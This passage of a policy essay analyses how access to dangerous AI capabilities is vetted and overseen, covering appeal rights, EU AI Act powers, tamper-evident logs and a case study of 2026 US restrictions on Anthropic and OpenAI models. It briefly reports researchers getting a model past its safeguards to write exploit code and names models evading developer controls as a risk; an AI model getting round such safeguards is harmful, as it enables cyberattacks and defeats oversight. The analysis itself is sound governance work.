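| The check, for a narrower capability | 1 | 1,000 |
| A lighter check, plus monitoring | 0.8 | 6,000 |

The appeals row assumes that reviewers decide correctly 90% of the time. They let 45,000 harmless people back in, but also, on average, about one more attacker. If each appeal took an hour, hearing them all would take about 28 people working full-time for a year. Many harmless people would not bother to appeal, though. If only half of the harmless people appealed, 27,500 would still be without access.

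Restricting only the dangerous capability, such as writing working exploits, works best in this example. Suppose only 20,000 harmless people want that capability, and everyone else can use the rest of the model without applying. The check then wrongly refuses 1,000 people and still stops nine attackers. Those 1,000 also lose much less, because they keep the rest of the model.

The lighter check catches 60% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the others. Of the malicious people who get in, monitoring then catches 80% before they do harm, and it wrongly suspends 0.1% of harmless users. The combination gives slightly better security than the strict check while wrongly denying access to far fewer people. It suits misuse that takes time, such as a long hacking campaign, but monitoring may come too late if a single answer is enough to cause a disaster. Monitoring also intrudes on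 everyone's privacy.

Real attackers will adapt to the check. Marshall and colleagues warn that approved researchers may share their passwords, that outsiders may impersonate them, and that proving someone's identity doesn't prove their intentions. Attackers can also keep trying, since Anthropic allows applicants to reapply every seven days. An attacker with a 10% chance of passing each time would have about a 65% chance of getting in within ten attempts, which would take nine weeks. Reviewers should therefore look at earlier applications and ask what has changed.

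### What American law requires of censors

A refused applicant needs to be able to appeal to someone other than the original reviewer. American law on film censorship is a useful guide to how such appeals should work.

Maryland used to require cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors before showing it. Ronald Freedman showed one without doing so, and a court convicted him even though the state admitted that the film would have passed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It did not forbid states to review films in advance, but it demanded safeguards, which the official U.S. Reports summarise as follows:

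- The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.
- Before a court rules, any restraint may only preserve the existing situation, and only for the shortest time compatible with sound procedure.
- A court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's system failed on all three counts, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The cinema had to go to court and prove its case, the ban lasted as long as the case did, and nothing guaranteed a prompt ruling. In a later case about films in Chicago, published by Justia, the Supreme Court found that a quick hearing was not enough either. The local court had to schedule a hearing within five days of the defendant's answer, but no rule ensured a prompt decision afterwards.

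Maryland changed its law, but a dissenting Supreme Court justice objected, in an opinion on FindLaw, that the cost and delay of fighting a refusal would still deter people. Appeals about AI should therefore be free or cheap, and much faster than Freedman's, which took two years to reach the Supreme Court, according to MTSU's *Freedman v. Maryland*. An applicant who won access to a hacking tool after two years would probably find that a free model had been able to do the same thing for more than a year.

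### How far the safeguards apply to AI

The constitutional right to free speech limits what governments may do, so a company that turns down an applicant on its own initiative doesn't have to follow *Freedman*. Its position is less clear if the government helped make the decision.

Whether a government agency can lawfully require a licence to release a model depends on whether the courts treat the model as speech. Mark and Scher argue that the law probably protects the algorithms that train a model, because people write and discuss them. It probably does not protect the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, because they are instructions to a machine and nobody reads them to learn someone's ideas. It probably does protect text that a person produces with a model, as that person's speech. The Supreme Court has also recognised that listeners have rights, which could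 help someone who wants to read a model's answers.

Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that the courts will give models a high level of protection. A licensing scheme would then need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. These safeguards might be unnecessary if the scheme regulated only the time, place or manner of speech without regard to its content. But a rule that blocks instructions for making biological weapons probably regulates content, in which case the government would have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

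The Supreme Court has accepted national security as such an interest without proof of an imminent attack. In 2010 it upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. A narrow rule on biological weapons might therefore survive a court challenge.

The safeguards are good design even where the law doesn't require them. In the vetting example, 99.999% of applicants are harmless, so it makes sense to presume that an applicant is harmless until the agency has evidence otherwise. For a capability that could start a pandemic, even one wrong approval may be unacceptable, and the agency could reasonably ask applicants to show why they need it. The agency should still give reasons for its decisions and meet a deadline.

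### The test in Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would test the models and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their tests. A federal judge, rather than an agency, would make the final decision (BagheeraAltered, *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, 2026).

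Anthropic called these "sensible policies". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Republican and one Democratic member of Congress. He argues that the draft might even make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Safety advocates responded angrily, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Anthropic then said it would rewrite part of the bill.

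Like *Freedman*, the draft requires the government to prove its case to a judge, which would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike. The draft's main weakness is the word "imminent". A model that could help someone design a virus is dangerous before anyone plans to use it, but a judge might have to wait for signs of a plan before ruling for the government.

Another difficulty is that the public bears the risk of delay if the model is already available while the judge decides. That may be tolerable for a hosted model, but not for open weights. A better law could let an agency delay the release of weights for a few days, after which the delay would lapse unless a judge extended it. *Freedman* allows a short restraint of this kind.

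According to press reports, the bill is also about blocking a model for everyone, so it would not help a researcher find out why a developer had approved her rival and refused her.

### Two ways to check on power

The European Union already has published rules for examining AI companies and their models. *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and other information. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines. If the information is insufficient, or if a model may pose a risk to the EU as a whole, *Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

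Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may get the same access as the developer's own employees, and even the model's weights. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Before fining a developer, it must let the developer see the evidence and have at least 21 days to reply. In urgent cases, though, the Commission can keep a model off the market after only a preliminary finding that the developer broke the rules, and the regulation sets no time limit on that block.

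Developer-run verification is a very different kind of check:

| | EU powers over developers | Developer-run verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Companies that develop general-purpose models | People who want a restricted capability |
| Source of the power | A public law | A contract that the user accepts |
| Reasons | The Commission must state them in each request | The company decides how much to explain |
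| Chance to respond | At least 21 days before a fine | Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days |
| Outside review | The EU's courts | Usually none, unless the company broke the contract |
| Speed | Weeks or months | About two days for Anthropic's lowest tier |
| Main penalty | Fines or removal of the model from the market | Loss of access |

Verification by contract is quicker, and a company can adjust it as soon as attackers find a weakness. The EU's rules are better at stopping the body in charge from acting arbitrarily, but their protections for developers don't extend to the people developers turn away. For example, Articles 91 and 92 give no right of appeal to a Spanish security researcher whom Anthropic refuses.

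A legislature could combine the two systems. Developers would continue to vet applicants, but they would have to give reasons, keep records of refusals and let a regulator inspect them. The EU's procedure for sensitive documents lets outside lawyers and experts read them in full on a developer's behalf if they promise not to pass them on, even to the developer. Where a refusal relied on secret evidence, the applicant's lawyer could read it on the same terms.

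The EU's powers are new and barely tested. The Commission gained them on 2 August and sent its first formal requests three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Legal powers are also of limited use without enough skilled people. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small and that few independent experts can evaluate those models, and cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from November, which warns that the most demanding rules still depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

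Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. An evaluator who hoped for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient. A public fund that charged every developer and chose the evaluators would avoid this.

### What overseers need

Someone also has to watch the officials and firms that have access. Suppose an agency makes two million requests to a restricted model each year, and an auditor reads 1,000 of them at random. If 0.5% of the requests are improper, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of those. But if officials made only 20 requests to investigate journalists, the sample would have about a 1% chance of including any of them.

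An AI model could read all two million requests. If it wrongly flagged one proper request in 1,000, people would have to check about 2,000 false alarms, which is manageable. The reviewing model would need to be about as capable as the agency's, because officials could otherwise word their requests in ways it could not interpret.

Legislators, judges and the opposition also need comparable AI that ministers can't monitor or cut off. Legislators need staff who know how to use it, and the power to demand an agency's records. In a 2004 article on emergency powers, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed giving opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee such powers.

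None of them can do much without good records. Each entry should show who made the request, when, for what purpose, under what legal authority, what the model answered and what the official did next. To deter officials from altering old entries, the system can add to each one a short code calculated from the entry before it. An altered entry would no longer match the codes that follow it, and anyone who had saved a later code before the change could detect it.

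Someone outside the agency should hold a copy of the records, but this can be difficult. Under the EU's rules, the Commission may require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access to keep an evaluation confidential. That is sensible, since a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them. But it also means the developer can't show how the Commission used its access. A court or an independent auditor could keep a sealed log, which would protect the test and still allow someone to investigate abuse.

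### When the restriction ends

A restriction can end on a fixed date or when a specified event occurs, such as the release of an open-weight model with the same capability. A fixed date is easy to enforce but may come too early or too late. An event follows the danger more closely, but officials can argue that the new model isn't quite good enough. It is safest to use both, so that the restriction ends at whichever comes first unless someone renews it. For cyber capabilities, six months would be a reasonable starting point, because open models have been catching up quickly.

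Who renews the restriction matters as much as how often it is renewed. A yearly deadline does little to limit a power if the person who benefits from it can extend it with a signature. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one over Iran, which began in November 1979, for more than four decades.

Ackerman suggested that a state of emergency should need a simple majority in the legislature at first, then 60% after two months, 70% after four and 80% from then on. A similar rule for AI would let a government act quickly against a sudden danger, but it would need broad support, including from the opposition, to keep a capability from the public for long. But a small minority could eventually end a restriction that was still necessary. For a capability as dangerous as designing a pandemic virus, a legislature might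 prefer an ordinary law that it reviews every few years.

### How such schemes go wrong

Even a well-designed scheme can deteriorate, and there are usually signs:

| Problem | How it happens | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Reviewers trust applicants they know or need | Similar applicants get different answers, and donors or big customers do better |
| Capture | Overseers depend on a company or agency for money, information or future jobs | They hardly ever disagree with it |
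| Permanent "temporary" measures | The people who benefit from a restriction can renew it | Each renewal repeats the old reasons without new evidence |
| Expansion | Officials find new uses for a power they already have | The list of restricted capabilities grows, but the stated danger doesn't |
| Oversight in name only | Overseers lack staff, tools or records | Their reports describe meetings and policies but no decisions that they reversed |

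Large firms may get approval more often because of favouritism or because their security is better. An overseer may rarely object because it has been captured or because the agency behaves well. To test for favouritism, an auditor can submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's political connections or spending with the developer. To test for capture, a second team can review a sample of cases without knowing the original decisions.

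Temporary restrictions are harder to test, because officials can always say that the danger remains. Officials should have to write down what evidence would persuade them to end a restriction before it begins. If that evidence appears and they change the standard, outsiders will at least be able to see the change.

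## Applying the tests: the United States in June and July 2026

Within two weeks in June 2026, the American government restricted two companies' newest models. It ordered Anthropic not to supply foreigners and asked OpenAI to limit its initial release to a small group of approved customers. Both restrictions had ended by 8 July, and officials, companies and journalists have since published enough information to judge the restrictions.

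### What happened

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Three parts of it concern access to the most capable models:

- The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets a classified threshold for cyber capabilities. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
- A developer may volunteer to give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
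- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Trump did not define a trusted partner in the order or limit how long partners could have a model before the public got it. He stated that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026). Altman said the final version "gets the balance right", and Anthropic also welcomed it.

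Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to give either model to foreign nationals, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

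Lutnick did not describe the danger in his letter, and officials gave the company only verbal evidence of it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The officials' concern apparently came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

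The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June he lifted all the controls, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government testing.

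OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. Instead it started with about 20 partners, because two White House offices had asked for a limited release, according to Quartz (2026). Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, as the Center for American Progress notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

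### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its voluntary framework for future models by the August deadline but declined to publish it. Axios (2026) reported in September that officials showed it to selected companies on 4 August but did not let them scan or photograph it.

People who attended or heard about the meeting described some of the framework's contents for an earlier article, *Scoop* (Axios, 2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the government's 30 days, the models have to stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that open models are exempt, though officials told the industry they might add them later.

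The order did not classify the framework, but a White House official said this didn't oblige the government to "broadcast" it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework on 1 September. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group also wanted to know which companies took part and what law the government relied on. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the government replied on 30 October that it would release none of the 30 records it had found. The records include the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling AI companies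 which partners could use a model early. Officials argue that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists and that disclosure could gravely damage national security. The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was evidently still approving early customers two months after it cleared GPT-5.6.

### Verdicts on the two restrictions

The order to Anthropic does worse than the request to OpenAI on most of the six questions, mainly because it took more from more people, lasted longer and came with threats.

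| Question | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a good enough reason? | For a few days, but not for 18 (moderate confidence) | Yes, for a short test (moderate) |
| Did it delay dangerous users? | Very little, while it stopped everyone else (fairly high) | Perhaps slightly, along with everyone else (low) |
| Were those left out protected? | Americans partly, foreigners badly (moderate) | Too little is public to say |
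| Did it create unchecked power? | Yes (high) | Yes, but less (moderate) |
| Could it let a few rule without the many? | No (high) | No (high) |
| Was it authorised, open to challenge and limited in time? | Authority doubtful (moderate), no appeal or end date (high) | No decision to appeal against and no fixed end, though it was brief (high) |

### The security case

The best argument for the order to Anthropic is that officials had to act before they knew how bad the problem was. The gap found in Fable's safeguards might have been minor or the first of many, and Anthropic considered the underlying model better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Lutnick relied partly on a rule meant to keep products from foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks the models' reported abilities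 give concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that strongly criticises the administration's approach, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and adds that another administration might have done much the same.

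Critics question the evidence because weaker models found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch. The official who spoke to Axios said instead that the administration had asked Anthropic, without success, to hold the models back. Both accounts could be true if different officials gave different answers, but that would not reflect well on the process.

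Some critics also suspect a grudge, because the Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic in court for months. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government never explained why it had singled out this company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global (2026) reports. On 19 June, with the models still offline, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and was not a security threat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). His statement is slight evidence against a grudge, but the public evidence isn't enough to establish the motive.

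The breadth of the order is easier to judge. Fear of a gap in Fable's safeguards is a reason to suspend Fable, or just its work on software security. It doesn't explain the ban on Mythos 5, which approved partners were already using with fewer safeguards. Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, but that was a reason to cut off those partners. Neither worry explains why a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not use a model she might have helped build.

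An overbroad rule is excusable if it lasts only a weekend. But the Commerce Department's own AI testers at CAISI could have checked within a few days whether other models did the same things. After that, the case for keeping the rule is weak unless the government knew something it has not disclosed.

The government wanted to test GPT-5.6's security before a wider release. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the model's strongest version roughly matched Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits while producing about a third as much text, but did not manage a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers. Trying such a model on a few customers first is sensible, and OpenAI also used the preview to see whether its safeguards blocked honest work. The case for the limited release is weaker because OpenAI had already been previewing the model with officials for a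 month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). That is about as long as the review period in the executive order.

### Who had to wait

Anthropic said that Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom presumably had no interest in hacking. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, although they could still use Anthropic's other models. The loss also weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

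Attackers lost very little if the Amazon technique was the only way past the safeguards. The government's best reply is that it was worried about the next technique. No open model could then do what Mythos could, so a method that bypassed all of Fable's safeguards would have given opportunistic attackers capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere. But nobody had found such a method after thousands of hours of testing, and Anthropic was watching for anyone who did.

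The suspension could also have given defenders time to deploy repairs, but only about 18% of repairs would be in place after 18 days if each takes three months on average, as assumed earlier. The order also took away one of the best tools for making repairs.

GPT-5.6 reached everyone, including attackers, 12 days late. OpenAI objected that such a process withholds the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners, and said it should not become "the long-term default". The delay probably did little harm, because people still had the previous model. Whether it did any good depends on what the testers found. Outsiders are unlikely to learn that soon, because Tillipman notes, citing press reports, that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration set up the new system.

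The exemption for open models matters more in the long run. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese models, because Chinese companies have no reason to volunteer. Once an open model has caught up, a 30-day review mostly delays American companies and their customers.

### Hospitals, banks and allies

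As written, the executive order does more for people without access than Project Glasswing did at its launch. Trump told officials to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He also told them to set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. A small clinic that never qualifies as a trusted partner could benefit from both.

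However, the clinic can't enforce these instructions to officials, because the order creates no legal rights. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it is unclear who will pay for the clearinghouse. The deadline for setting it up was 2 July, so it can't have helped anyone much while Fable and Mythos were offline. The partial restoration helped more, because it gave Mythos 5 back to organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, whose customers would suffer from an attack.

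Foreigners did worse, since on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to its partners abroad. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the British defence institute RUSI argues that allies learned they could lose a leading model overnight if the US government chose. It expects some countries to turn to open Chinese models, as Singapore's national AI programme has already done. That would weaken American control over who uses advanced AI, which the order was meant to protect.

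The government might fairly answer that its first duty is to its own citizens and that it could not vet every foreign hospital in two weeks, but it could have let Anthropic's existing partners in allied countries continue. The public does not know who most of the roughly 20 GPT-5.6 partners were or whether they had to help anyone else.

### Whether "voluntary" was accurate

The strongest evidence that OpenAI acted freely is that it was already working with the administration on the release before the order to Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's. The executive order doesn't compel anyone either. Its disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models and doesn't limit agencies' other powers, so Lutnick did not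 breach it by using export law ten days later.

But OpenAI agreed to the request while a government order was keeping its main rival's best models offline. Altman called the limited preview "bad news" when he announced it. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. The Center for American Progress concludes that the administration had in effect created a licensing system. Transformer agrees and calls it the worst kind, because the decision was arbitrary and came after people were already using the model. It still thinks truly dangerous models probably need government oversight.

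Tillipman describes a form of pressure that would work even if officials never threatened anyone. An agency that buys AI can give a higher score to bidders whose models the government has reviewed. Other agencies copy this preference, it becomes a minimum requirement, and contractors then demand the same from their suppliers. Security checks for cloud services went through similar stages, from guidance to a practical condition of selling to the government and finally to law. A developer could end up needing the government's approval, which would in effect be a licence.

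Large developers may also like the arrangement. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that it lets them help write the rules and choose the partners, which protects them from smaller rivals. RUSI says that a company may gain commercially from being a trusted partner, but has little bargaining power when it negotiates alone with the government.

"Voluntary" therefore described the executive order accurately but was misleading about OpenAI's position on 26 June. OpenAI might well have agreed without pressure, so its case shows less unchecked power than Anthropic's. Lutnick could shut down a product used around the world without the agreement of anyone outside his department, which comes close to Pettit's power to interfere "with impunity and at will". Congress questioned the decision but could not quickly reverse it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*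 (Nolan, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that people can see and question what it does.

### Political advantage

Neither restriction gave officials anything like the power to rule without public cooperation. From 26 June to 1 July, selected institutions had Mythos 5 while the public had neither of the new Anthropic models. But everyone could still use other capable models, and a lead of a few days would do little to help officials replace an army or a civil service. There is no public evidence that anyone used that lead against political opponents.

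Repeated use is a greater concern. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nothing in the executive order would prevent this. Just Security points out that the order also does not require that a model ever be released beyond the trusted partners.

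Two reported features of the August framework would help. Several officials take part in the review, so no single office controls it, and the logs should show who used a model. These safeguards would be stronger if someone outside the executive branch could read the logs.

### Authority, appeal and expiry

Lutnick claimed two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if its product might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

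Mayer Brown doubts that these powers extend far enough. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. Nobody had previously used the rule on military intelligence to require licences for every foreigner in the world. Just Security notes that such private letters are common for chip sales to China, but that this one was far broader than any before it.

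The government can reasonably reply that an emergency power requiring several signatures might be used too late. Kessler said that the law did not require him to consult other departments before sending the letter. Congress also wrote the 2018 act in broad terms, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security. A court might have upheld the order, so it is only moderately likely that the order was illegal.

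The lack of an appeal or an end date is clearer. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same, what would persuade him to restore access and who would decide. Anthropic's customers needed to know these things from the start. When Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, he left the rest in force "until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

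Anthropic could negotiate with the department every day, but its customers could only sue. One with employees in Canada did, though a court would have had to move very fast to help any customer within 18 days.

A company that wanted GPT-5.6 during the preview had even less to challenge. No official had issued an order, and OpenAI could say that the government was choosing the customers, while the government could reply that OpenAI had volunteered. The wait was short, and OpenAI said from the start that it expected a broad release within weeks, but it could not promise a date because the release depended on officials having no further concerns.

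### Changes that would have altered the verdicts

A narrower order to Anthropic would have made the most difference. Lutnick could have asked the company to block all security work on Fable 5 while it fixed the gap. This was probably feasible within days, because the model could already pass suspicious requests to an older one. Translators and teachers would have lost nothing, and the order would have mainly affected people who might be dangerous and the defenders who resemble them. Vetted defenders, including those in allied countries, could have kept Mythos 5.

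The government's reason for the order would have been stronger if CAISI had run the Amazon tests on rival models in the first week and given Anthropic the results. If only Fable had passed, restricting it for 18 days would have been easy to defend. If the others had passed too, the government would have had to restrict them as well or drop the order.

Congress could have granted the missing authority in advance. The Center for American Progress wants a law that lets the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. If such an order lapsed after seven days unless a judge extended it, the United States would probably pass the test on procedure instead of clearly failing it. Anthropic has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

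Developers also need to know the standard before they release a model. Tillipman suggests that CAISI publish the testing method and accredit outside testers, while the NSA keeps the details of threats in a secret annex. Mayer Brown mentions a published export control, from which every developer could learn which technical features worry the government. Either approach would have made it harder for the government to single out one company, and would have helped that company prove it if the government did.

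For GPT-5.6, the government could have promised in writing not to punish a developer for refusing, whether by imposing export controls or withholding contracts. That would have made "voluntary" a much more accurate description. The government could also have set an end date for the preview and required written reasons for any extension.

The trusted partners need their own rules. Officials could publish the selection criteria, let rejected applicants appeal, and name the partners once a model is generally available, since secrecy then protects little. They could also require partners to pass on warnings and fixes to people without access. If one political party receives access, officials could give its rivals the same access on the same day.
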